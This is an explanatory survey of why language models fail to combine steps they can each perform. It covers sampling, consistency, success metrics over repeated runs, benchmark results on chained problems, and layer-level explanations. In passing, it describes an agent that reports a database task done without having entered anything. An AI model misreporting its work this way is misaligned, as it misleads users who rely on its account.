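# Compositional and agentic failures in large language models, and whether inconsistency causes them

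## What are compositional failures, agentic failures and inconsistency?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write new text, one small piece at a time. Systems built on these models write software, answer medical questions and handle customer complaints, but their failures are often surprising given what they can do. A *compositional failure* occurs when a model can carry out every step of a task separately but gets the whole task wrong. An *agentic failure* occurs when a model that acts in an environment, such as a web browser or a company's database, does not achieve the result its user asked for. *Inconsistency* occurs when a model gives different answers to the same question on different occasions, or gives answers to related questions that cannot all be right.

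Inconsistency may be related to compositional and agentic failures, but whether it is depends a good deal on how one defines inconsistency and counts successes.

### Language models, reasoning and agents

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The probability of token i is then exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where z_i is the token's score and T is a setting called the *temperature*. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats.

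In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a toy customer-support assistant with four possible next tokens. At a temperature (T) of 1, its scores give probabilities of about 64% for looking up the order, 20% for escalating the case, 14% for asking a clarifying question and 2% for denying the request. *Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, looks up the order every time. *Sampling*, which draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, starts with a different action in more than a third of runs. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 87%, and raising T to 2 cuts it to 45%.

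Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means greedy decoding, removes the random draw but not all of the variation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. In the fast routines that run large models, that order depends partly on how many requests are being processed together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and every later token is then based on different text.

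A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Reasoning models* are models trained to produce such chains, often long ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits these models with much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science. Writing a step down changes the task because the intermediate result becomes part of the text that the model reads next. A model that answers straight away has to combine the steps inside the network, which is called *latent reasoning*.

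An *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it stops. It acts through *tool calls*, pieces of output in a set format that the surrounding software parses as commands, such as running a search or issuing a refund. The software executes each command and returns the result to the model as text. This software is called the *scaffold*, and it supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations in one run.

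Sampling matters more when a model acts in a loop. In a conversation, an unlikely token may change only the wording, but in an agent, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, it can become a different tool call, which returns different information that shapes every later choice. Agents also vary for reasons outside the model, since web pages change and databases fill up. Comparing two runs is therefore a fair test of the model's own consistency only if the experimenter resets the environment between them.

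### One question and its parts

A compositional task has the form f(g(x)), which means applying g to the input and then f to the result. If the task is to find the birth year of a book's author, g maps the title to the author and f maps the author to the year. Longer tasks nest more functions.

*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) studies whether a model's direct answers match its stepwise ones. It gives the example "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", which has three parts: "When did World War 2 end?", "Who was President at that time?" and "Who was that person's wife?" The answers are 2 September 1945 (the date of Japan's formal surrender), Harry Truman and Bess Truman.

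A model also has to carry enough detail from one step to the next. Suppose its first answer is "1945". The next question then has two correct answers, because Franklin Roosevelt was president until he died in April of that year and Harry Truman succeeded him. The model can answer both questions correctly and still wrongly give Eleanor Roosevelt as the final answer.

If a model answers each part correctly when asked separately but replies "Eleanor Roosevelt" to the full question, that is a compositional failure. The *compositionality gap* is the share of full questions a model gets wrong, counting only those whose parts it all answers correctly on their own. Researchers first reported this gap in GPT-3, released in 2020. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found it again in much larger models and in some reasoning models, though the reasoning models did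 better.

Models can also fail without forgetting an intermediate result. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics problem with two intermediate steps. Qwen3-8B, a small model run with its reasoning mode off, solved both steps in all eight attempts. When the researchers gave it the full problem with a list of the steps and both answers, it failed all eight attempts. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the problem with the same help in six of eight attempts, so the help was adequate.

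An agent might be asked to answer the First Lady question and enter her name in a museum's database. It has to search, read the results, choose a name, call the database tool correctly and stop. It might search for "First Lady 1945", open a page about Eleanor Roosevelt and record her name. It might find Bess Truman but overwrite the wrong entry, or report that the work is done without having entered anything. All of these are agentic failures, but only recording the wrong name looks like a compositional failure. An agent can fail in many more ways than a model answering a question, and an explanation of one failure may not apply to the others.

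### Kinds of inconsistency

*Run-to-run consistency* means that a model gives the same result each time it runs on the same input. A model lacks this consistency if it answers the same question with "Bess Truman" in one run and "Eleanor Roosevelt" in the next.

*Cross-query consistency* is whether a model's answers to different but related questions are compatible. The simplest relation is paraphrase. For example, "Who was the US president's wife at the close of the Second World War?" should get the same name as the original wording. Questions can also be logically related. A model that names Bess Truman, but also agrees that Eleanor Roosevelt was First Lady for all of 1945, has contradicted itself even though neither question rewords the other.

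*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers should train models for consistency directly, gives a general definition of consistency that covers all of this. The definition specifies a relation between inputs and a relation between outputs, and a model is consistent if the second holds whenever the first does. If the inputs are paraphrases, for example, the outputs should mean the same thing. If two statements contradict each other, a model that calls one true must call the other false.

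A model is *compositionally consistent* on a question if its direct answer matches the answer it reaches by working through the parts. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "What is the runtime of the best movie of 2022?" If a model names *Everything Everywhere All at Once* as the best film, its direct answer should match the runtime it gives for that film, 2 hours and 19 minutes. The test works even though there is no fact about which film was best, because it only compares the model's answers with each other. On the First Lady question, a model that reaches Bess Truman by steps and Eleanor Roosevelt directly is compositionally inconsistent.

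The remaining kind of mismatch is between what a model says about itself and what it does. A model may say that it would check the date of the surrender before answering the question, and then answer without checking. It may also say that a user's opinion would not sway it, and then switch to Eleanor Roosevelt when a user mentions believing that she is the answer. Chen and colleagues study a narrow version of this mismatch. They test whether a model can predict its own response to a given prompt, which they call hypothetical consistency.

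A model can be consistent in every way and still be wrong. If it firmly holds the false belief that Roosevelt lived to see the end of the war, it will answer "Eleanor Roosevelt" in every run, however the question is worded, and whether it answers directly or step by step. But when a factual question has one correct answer and a model gives two incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong, although we cannot tell from the conflict alone which.

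The term "self-consistency" has two meanings. Chen and colleagues call a model self-consistent if it gives equivalent answers to equivalent prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, use the term for the procedure of sampling several chains of thought for a single question and keeping the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning. *Majority voting* is a plainer name for this. The procedure relies on the model's answers varying between runs, since a vote among identical answers changes nothing.

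### Counting successes over repeated runs

Because runs differ, a single success rate leaves a lot out. Three measures are in common use:

- **pass@1** is the chance of success in one run.
- **pass@k** is the chance of success in at least one of k runs.
- **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the chance of success in all k runs.

Pass@k suits tasks where something can pick out a good attempt from several, as automatic tests can for code. Pass^k is more informative for a service where every run reaches a customer, and Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it for that purpose in *τ-bench*.

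To estimate these quantities, one runs a task n times and counts the successes, c. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n runs. In C(n−c, k) of them every run is a failure, and in C(c, k) every run is a success. Hence the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

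and one averages them over all the tasks in the test. With 7 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, there are 120 possible picks. Only one consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 99%. Thirty-five consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 29%.

Estimating pass@k or pass^k by raising the observed success or failure rate to a power is simple but biased. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the pass@k estimator, shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. In this example, where the observed success rate is 0.7, it gives 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, rather than 99%. The shortcut overestimates pass^k, giving 0.7³, or 34%, rather than 29%.

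*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimators require the n runs to be independent draws from the model, and that n should be comfortably larger than k. Some evaluators unknowingly violate independence by counting the test cases that one program passes as separate attempts.

Suppose two systems each have a pass@1 of 90%. System A solves nine out of ten tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth. System B solves each task with probability 0.9, independently on each attempt.

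| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| Tasks solved in some but not all of eight runs | 0% | 57% |
| Tasks never solved in eight runs | 10% | almost 0% |

These systems have the same ordinary accuracy score but different faults. System A is completely consistent and fails the same tenth of its tasks on every run. Running it again wastes money, and it will improve only by gaining an ability it lacks. System B can do every task, but none of them reliably. A majority vote over three runs would raise its accuracy to at least 97%, while System A would stay at 90%.

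Researchers distinguish the two faults in several ways. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them consistently, inconsistently or never, as in the lower rows of the table. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by pass@1. With k = 8, that ratio is 1 for System A and about 0.48 for System B.

Real systems fall between these two imaginary ones. If p is the chance of success on a particular task, pass^k is the average of p^k over tasks. For a fixed pass@1, pass^k is lowest when p is the same for every task, as in System B, and highest when every p is either 0 or 1, as in System A. With two runs, pass^2 equals the square of pass@1 plus the variance of p across tasks. That variance is zero for System B and 0.09 for System A, so pass^2 is 81% for System B and 90% for System A.

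### The independence baseline

The 43% in the table is 0.9 raised to the eighth power. This is an *independence baseline*, the success rate we would expect if errors on separate runs, or on separate parts of a task, were unrelated.

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni et al., 2024) provides the standard case of compositional failure. It chains pairs of school arithmetic problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. In one pair, the number of female unicorns in Scotland becomes the size of a locker. If a model solves the first set of problems at a rate S₁ and the second at S₂, its expected rate on the chained pairs is S₁ × S₂. The reasoning gap is the observed rate minus this product, so it is negative when a model falls short. A model that solves 90% of each set should solve 81% of the pairs even if it has no trouble with composition, because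 each pair gives it two chances to make an ordinary mistake. If it solved only 70%, the shortfall of 11 points would need some further explanation.

The assumption that errors on the parts are independent suits some tasks better than others. It is reasonable for a unicorn problem and a locker problem, which have little in common. But the parts of the First Lady question share a subject, and a model that knows little about the Truman years may well miss both the president and his wife. When errors cluster like this, the model gets both parts right more often than the product of the two accuracies suggests. A model that is 90% accurate on each of two parts could get both right in anywhere from 80% to 90% of cases. If the true figure is 88% and the model scores 81% on the combined questions, comparing its score with the product shows no shortfall, even though combining the parts has lowered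 its accuracy by 7 points.

The compositionality gap avoids this difficulty because it counts only cases where the model got every part right, but inconsistency can still inflate it. Suppose a model behaves like System B on the parts of two-step questions, getting each part right in 90% of runs. An experimenter asks each part once, keeps the questions where both answers were correct, and then asks the combined versions. Even if the model combines steps flawlessly, it has to do both steps again, and it will get both right only 81% of the time. The experimenter records a 19% gap that is unrelated to composition. A model that behaved like System A would show no gap. Greedy decoding reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the combined question is a new prompt and an unreliable answer may change with the wording.

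### Three possible links

As that example shows, some of the connection between inconsistency and failure is arithmetic. If a task has one right answer, a system that gives different answers in different runs must fail in some of them, which lowers its pass^k. Evidence about causes has to show that one kind of inconsistency goes along with a different kind of failure, or that changing one changes the other. Inconsistency and failure could be related in three ways.

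Inconsistency could be a cause of failure. For example, the museum's agent might establish early in its trajectory that Truman was president, then fill in the entry twenty steps later as though it had been Roosevelt. Each step would look fine on its own, but the contradiction between them would ruin the result. If failures happen this way, making a model more consistent without changing its knowledge should make it fail less.

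The inconsistency could instead be a **symptom**. A model may fail to combine the steps inside the network, answer "Eleanor Roosevelt" directly, and still reach Bess Truman when it takes the steps one by one. In that case, the failure to combine the steps causes the mismatch between the two answers. Bottman and colleagues use such mismatches as a warning that an answer may be wrong, which is valuable because it needs no answer key. But forcing the two answers to agree may not fix the failure, since it could just as easily change the correct answer to Eleanor Roosevelt.

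Or inconsistency and failure could be **effects of a common cause**. If a model's training data contained little about the spring and summer of 1945, the model might give different names on different runs and also get the combined question wrong, without either problem causing the other. More data would then help with both, but only making the model give the same name each time would not fix its answer to the combined question. Pres and colleagues propose a more general common cause. Developers train models by scoring each answer separately, so the training does not directly reward answers that fit together. Pres and colleagues trace failures as different as flattery of users and faulty logical generalisation to this practice, but they are arguing for a research programme and leave open how much of any particular failure it explains.

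These links can hold at the same time, and their relative importance may depend on the kind of inconsistency. For example, differences in an agent's behavior between runs could directly cause failures even if contradictions between its answers to separate questions were only a symptom.

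## How often do models know the parts but miss the whole?

Tests of composition compare a model's score on combined questions with its scores on the separate parts. If a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get both right 81% of the time, so only a score below 81% needs further explanation.

Researchers compare how models do on the parts and on the whole in several ways, so their percentages mean different things. Suppose a model attempts 100 two-step questions. When asked the steps separately, it gets the first step right for 90 questions, the second right for 90, and both right for 82. It answers 60 of the full two-step questions correctly, including 56 of the 82 for which it got both steps right.

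| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality gap: wrong answers among questions with both parts right | 26 / 82 | 32% |
| Shortfall from the independence baseline | 81 − 60 | 21 points |
| Shortfall from the share with both parts right | 82 − 60 | 22 points |
| Share of all wrong answers where both parts were right | 26 / 40 | 65% |

All four rows describe the same model.

### From GPT-3 to chained school problems

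Ofir Press and colleagues named the gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). Their questions join two facts, for example by asking when the person who gave the "I have a dream" speech died. The gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models grew, which suggested that size alone would not close it. They also proposed a remedy called *self-ask*, in which the model writes and answers follow-up questions before giving a final answer.

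In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues applied the test to arithmetic with Compositional GSM, the 1,200 pairs of chained school problems described in the previous section. After linking each pair, they ran the second solution as code to recompute its answer. They measured how far models fell below the independence baseline, and compared an expensive and a cheap model from each of four families.

| Family | Expensive model | Shortfall (points) | Cheap model | Shortfall (points) |
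|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini | 1.5 Pro | 5.8 | 1.5 Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 4.9 | 8B | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 18 | 9B | 37.3 |

The cheap models did about as well as the expensive ones on single problems, or slightly worse, so an ordinary test would have missed most of this difference. Training in mathematics did not remove the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves over 80% of a set of difficult high-school competition problems but solved fewer than 60% of the chained school problems.

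Hosseini and colleagues found that most models did equally well when the numbers in the original problems changed, which rules out memorisation of those problems as the explanation. Some models got the first problem wrong because another problem followed it in the prompt, often by overlooking a word such as "each". Others solved the first problem but then did worse on the second than when they saw it alone. An unrelated problem in the same prompt did little harm, so the difficulty came mainly from having to use the earlier answer.

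Training a model on single problems can make it worse at chained ones. Gemma 2 27B's scores on single and chained problems both rose during the first 100 steps of training on ordinary school problems. By 400 steps, its score on single problems had risen further, but its score on chained problems had fallen.

*R-Horizon* (2025) uses longer chains of problems and connects them differently. If the correct first answer is a and the next problem contains the number m, the model has to add m − a to its first answer. A correct first answer then gives m, so the next problem keeps its original numbers and solution. The experimenter can therefore estimate the expected score on the chain from pass rates on the single problems, without testing modified versions.

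### Combining common sense with arithmetic

GPT-4o's shortfall of 1.1 points suggests that by 2024 the strongest models could chain two similar steps almost as well as they could do them separately. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also holds when the two steps are of different kinds. Each question needs a common-sense choice followed by one arithmetic operation. In one, a person is tidying a garage that contains a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers. The electrical items go in a weatherproof cabinet, and the model has to work out that there are five of them.

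The commonsense part asks only which items go in the cabinet. The arithmetic part names those items and asks for the number. Experts wrote all 260 questions by hand and checked one another's work. The test set contains 180 of them. The questions cover housework, web shopping, science experiments, travel planning and a smart assistant. The model has no tools to call or environment to act in, so the test isolates reasoning from the other difficulties that agents face.

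Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 open-weight models, from 1.5 to 141 billion parameters, and had each write a chain of thought. Median accuracy was above 85% on each step alone, and the models got both steps right in nearly 75% of cases, but median accuracy on the combined questions was 42%.

The 16 models examined more closely got both steps right 80% of the time on average and the whole right 51% of the time, a difference of 29 points. Their published scores, averaged by type of training, are below.

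| Group | Both steps right separately | Whole right | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six instruction-tuned models | 82% | 55% | 27 |
| Five reasoning models trained on worked solutions | 79% | 51% | 28 |
| Five reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning | 78% | 46% | 32 |
| People without expert training | 79% | 83% | −4 |

The reasoning models did no better than the others. This may partly be because every model was shown two short worked examples and limited to 2,048 tokens of output. Alazraki and colleagues consider that limit ample for two easy steps, but some reasoning models ordinarily write much more. The human participants were 45 crowdworkers who could not use a calculator or a search engine. No one saw both a question and its parts, which may be why the group did slightly better on the full questions than on the two parts together.

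In about three quarters of the cases where a model failed the combined question, it had answered both steps correctly when it saw them separately. The proportion was 58% for models of up to 8 billion parameters and 83% for those of 14 billion or more. A model with no trouble combining steps could produce a similar figure, so these results are not decisive. If a model gets each step right in 90% of runs, and its errors are random and unrelated across prompts, it will have answered both separate steps correctly in 81% of the cases where it fails the combined question.

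The 29-point difference between accuracy on both parts and accuracy on the whole is better evidence, because run-to-run inconsistency does not by itself produce such a difference. The same imaginary model would get both parts right 81% of the time and the whole right 81% of the time. Inconsistency can still inflate the count of cases where a model gets both parts right but the whole wrong.

Alazraki and colleagues gave the same 16 models two older tests and found almost no drop from parts to whole. On MultiArith, a set of two-step arithmetic problems, the models' scores were nearly perfect and the average difference was less than one point. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-fact questions by Press and colleagues, the models got both facts right 53% of the time and the whole question right 52% of the time. In more than 80% of their Bamboogle failures, the models also missed one of the facts when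 asked for it alone.

The choice of baseline matters on Bamboogle. The correct baseline is the share of questions on which a model gets both parts right, which is 53%. Multiplying each model's accuracies on the two parts gives an average of only 48%, because the models' errors cluster on the same questions. Against that lower figure, a score of 52% would look better than expected. On AgentCoMa the two baselines are nearly the same. For Llama 3.3 70B, the product is 90.2% and the share with both steps right is 90.0%.

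### Explanations for the AgentCoMa gap

Clutter in the combined questions explains perhaps a quarter of the gap between expected and actual accuracy. The combined questions include quantities that the commonsense parts leave out. When Alazraki and colleagues put these numbers back into the commonsense parts, where they were irrelevant, average accuracy on that step fell from 88% to 81%. Multiplying these lower scores by the accuracies on the arithmetic step gives an expected score of about 73% on the combined questions, still 22 points above the actual 51%. Clutter matters more for small models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, lost 18 points on the commonsense step.

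The order of the steps doesn't seem to cause these failures. In a trial of 30 questions that put the arithmetic step before the commonsense step, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% and 70% on the separate steps and 37% on the full questions.

Alazraki and colleagues think that the models have seen few questions of this mixed kind in training and treat them as arithmetic. They offer three pieces of evidence:

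- A statistical test of how familiar a text is to a model gave lower scores for the combined questions than for either part.
- Llama 3.1 8B put slightly less weight on the question while writing its answer. The ratio was 70.8% for combined questions, against 71.5% and 72.2% for the parts. The difference is statistically significant but very small.
- In the same model, 39% of the neurons most relevant to the combined questions overlapped with those for the arithmetic step, and only 3% with those for the commonsense step. In GeneralReasoner 4B the figures were 54% and 10%.

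The neuron result is the most striking, but some of the overlap would probably appear even in a model that combined the steps perfectly. The method scores neurons by how much they contribute to the model's representation of the correct answer. A combined question and its arithmetic part have the same numerical answer and nearly the same wording, while the answer to the commonsense part is a list of objects. The analysis also covers only two small models, and because it does not intervene on the neurons, it can't show that the missing activity causes the errors.

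In one published failure, Llama 3.3 70B contradicted itself about basketball. The prompts described a fitness app that awards a medal for each sports event with at least 20 active athletes. When asked which events qualify, the model correctly left out basketball, because a match has only ten players. When asked to count the medals, it reasoned that a session might include several matches, awarded four medals for basketball and reached a total of seven instead of three. The two answers came from separate prompts, so the contradiction did not cause the mistake. It suggests that the model handled the commonsense step differently when it also had to count.

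### Whether writing out the steps helps

The models already used a chain of thought in every AgentCoMa result above. Self-ask, Press and colleagues' proposed remedy, reduced the average difference only from 29 points to 27. The model still has to make the right commonsense judgement after dividing up the question.

Stepwise prompting helped more in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026), a study of questions whose evidence is split between two documents. The researchers translated the questions and documents from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They also discarded any question that their models could answer without both documents. One question asks what government post was later held by the actress who played a certain film role. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the other says that she was chief of protocol.

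The measure is the share of Gemma 3 27B's wrong answers in which it got both parts right. When everything was in one language, the share was 18% for Chinese, 14% for English and 3% for Russian. When documents were in other languages, the averages ranged from 5% to 11%. The model's scores mostly fell when languages were mixed, and a larger proportion of its failures came from missing one of the parts, so mixing languages did not make it better at combining facts.

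Conversely, in up to 33% of the cases where the model answered the whole question correctly, it failed the question about the first document. Removing that document still made the correct answer less likely, so the model was using information that it could not state when asked. Answering the parts correctly is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for answering the whole question correctly.

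Meng and colleagues retested Gemma on the questions it had failed despite knowing both parts. Telling it to think step by step brought limited improvement. They then had it answer the two sub-questions in turn and showed it those answers before asking for the final one. The average overlap between the model's words and the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 7 to 40. Any new prompt would probably have brought some improvement, since they had picked these questions because the model got them wrong. But the sub-questions helped much more than the plain instruction, which suggests that part of the difficulty is working out the steps. Users rarely have the right sub-questions, and Meng and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool.

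*When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested four models that take spoken input, using a prompt that spelled out the order of the steps. The prompt raised all four models' scores on factual questions, by 2 to 15 points. On mathematics, it helped two models and hurt the other two, one of them by 11 points.

### Whether the models really know the parts

Part of a measured gap may come from facts that a model gets right only some of the time. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude such cases. Their 390 questions are about the dates and order of historical events, and each requires 2 to 11 facts. They count a question only if the model correctly answers each sub-question and every paraphrase of every fact.

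The paraphrase requirement removed 15% to 44% of the cases that an ordinary test would have kept, but lowered the measured failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Inconsistency across paraphrases therefore inflates the compositionality gap somewhat, but most of the gap remained in the small models tested (7 to 13 billion parameters).

The models also differed in ways that their knowledge does not explain. Three of them gave stable answers to 88% to 90% of the factual prompts. On questions that needed two facts, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes 3 failed 9 of 19. The samples are small, but the difference between no failures and nine is hard to attribute to chance. The failure rate rose steeply with the number of facts needed, as *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) found for other tasks. With eight facts, every model with enough cases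 to report failed at least 75% of the time. Letting the models write a chain of thought cut failures by a factor of three to five, so much of the gap came from having to combine the facts without writing anything down.

Models also fail this way on harder mathematics. Wang and colleagues tested six models on 354 problems, each with a list of intermediate steps. In 33% to 48% of problems, depending on the model, the model solved every intermediate step separately but never solved the full problem, even with all the intermediate answers in the prompt. After they removed probable grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%.

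Models do sometimes fail to combine steps they can solve, but 24% to 37% is best read as an upper limit for this set of problems. It doesn't estimate how often models fail at mathematics in general, because Wang and colleagues chose problems that a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had failed even though it solved their steps. They counted a step as solved if the model got it right once in eight attempts, and they didn't test the final step separately because its answer is the answer to the problem. Some of these failures could therefore come from a final step that the model can't do. When they reexamined 18 problems that had looked like genuine failures to combine steps, they found faulty reference answers in five. Qwen3-8B, a different model from the one that had originally failed the problems, solved 16 of the 18 at least once when given the intermediate answers.

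### The gap in newer models

Alazraki and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of closed models. They did not report how often these models got both steps right, so the comparison has to use the independence baseline instead.

| Model | Common sense | Arithmetic | Independence baseline | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4.5 | 84% | 84% | 71% | 68% |
| o1 | 80% | 84% | 67% | 60% |
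| o3-mini | 88% | 88% | 77% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 98% | 92% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 94% | 86% | 71% |

The Gemini models scored 25 and 15 points below the baseline. The OpenAI models came much closer to it, and GPT-4o exceeded it, but they answered only 60 early questions, too few to establish a difference of a few points. GPT-4o also missed about a quarter of the sums that take a single operation, which is odd and may mean that the early questions or their grading had faults. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

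*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, late 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and other models by putting several unrelated questions into one prompt. It used only questions that a model had solved in three out of three separate attempts, then remeasured the model's accuracy on each question alone in fresh runs, so that lucky successes would not count as lost ability. Opus 5's accuracy per question was about 7 percentage points lower with ten graduate-level science questions in a prompt than with one. Some smaller models lost far more. There was no such loss on questions that need little reasoning.

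No answer depends on another, so these errors cannot come from failing to carry a result from one question to the next. Li and colleagues found that the models they could examine wrote less reasoning per question as the number of questions grew, although they had plenty of room to write more. For k questions, the reasoning per question was roughly proportional to k^−0.54 (the median exponent across models and datasets), so each of ten questions gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The models still answer easy questions correctly, but they tend to fail those that need long reasoning. The same thing might happen in long chained tasks, in which case some apparent failures of composition would come from too little reasoning about each part.

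The gap between knowing the parts and getting the whole right has closed for two-fact questions and simple chained arithmetic, at least when a capable model writes out its reasoning. In early 2025 it was still large for questions that mix common sense with arithmetic, and small models still fail at long chains of facts that they reliably know. The size of the gap is uncertain for the strongest current models, because the result on Opus 5 comes from questions unrelated to one another, and the tests with dependent steps used older or smaller models.

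## Why do models fail to combine steps they can do?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. The model may compute an intermediate answer too late to use it, or it may have too few layers for the number of steps. It may be matching patterns from its training instead of working through the steps. Or the surrounding text may cause it to misstate a fact that it gets right when asked directly. These explanations suit different tasks, and more than one could be right.

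Two of the explanations depend on how the network computes. Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers, its *hidden representation*, which every layer updates. In each layer, *attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a second component, which seems to store many facts, processes each token separately. Information moves through the layers in only one direction during a pass, and each new token starts another pass from the first layer.

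### The order of the layers

Suppose a model has to complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" without writing anything else first. In one pass, it has to identify John Lennon and then look up his wife, Yoko Ono. Researchers call each lookup a *hop* and Lennon, who links the two facts, the *bridge entity*. If the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that store his marriage, it can know both facts and still fail.

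Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Llama 2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Completing this prompt in two hops means identifying the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recalling his mother. To look for the first hop, they converted the hidden representation at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" into token probabilities and checked whether Stevie Wonder's name was more likely there than when the prompt mentioned a different song. Across the prompts, the corresponding name was more likely in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

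To test the second hop, the researchers artificially strengthened the network's recall of Stevie Wonder. In about 60% of cases, this moved the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the question about his mother mentions Wonder by name. Both effects appeared together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Evidence for the first hop became clearer as the models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but evidence for the second did not. That would fit Press and colleagues' finding that the compositionality gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models grew.

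Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found more direct evidence. They compared questions that a model failed despite knowing both facts with questions that it answered correctly. To read a hidden representation, they copied it into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the representation encodes. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 of 32, on average, and the final answer at layer 13.5. When it failed, these averages were 11.9 and 17.2. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

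Biran and colleagues then tried to repair the failures by *back-patching*. They copied a hidden representation from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the prompt from there, so that the network could use the layers in between twice. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token they patched. It is the best evidence for this explanation, because back-patching changes the computation without adding knowledge. However, they counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some repairs may have been luck.

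The strongest objection comes from Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", so no model could have already memorised the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they wrote out the steps. But they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly, even though their training had included direct answers for 450 other people.

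If layer order were the only obstacle, accuracy should have been much higher, around 50%, because facts stored at random layers would fall in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the first 12 or so layers on the first facts and only the next 12 on the second, but accuracy stayed near chance.

The same model could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say directly when that person's favourite language came out. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only roughly 20% of the questions that combined them. The model can therefore do latent two-hop reasoning, but it succeeds far less often than the independence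 baseline of about 64% predicts.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model represents a name it is about to produce differently from one it has just read. This mismatch would matter for "Hay", which the model learns as the output of one fact and the input to another. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads it as input. Back-patching may work for a similar reason, since it returns a late representation to layers that normally handle inputs. *Looped* networks do this by design, passing information through the same layers more than once. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes them as a remedy after finding that models fail when the second hop falls outside their training distribution, even if they know both facts.

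Tests that use real facts can overstate latent reasoning, because a model may have read the answer to the whole question or seen both facts in one document. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document. They also cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found two-hop pathways operating alongside shortcuts.

Latent two-hop reasoning also develops late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, then asked them for people's birth years. Every model scored at least 99% on one-hop questions. On two-hop questions, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most of the others scored close to chance. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the large models' advantage. The leading commercial models are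 far larger and may well do better.

### Matching familiar patterns

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Faith and Fate* that models recall fragments of similar problems from their training and join them together, rather than learning general procedures for combining steps.

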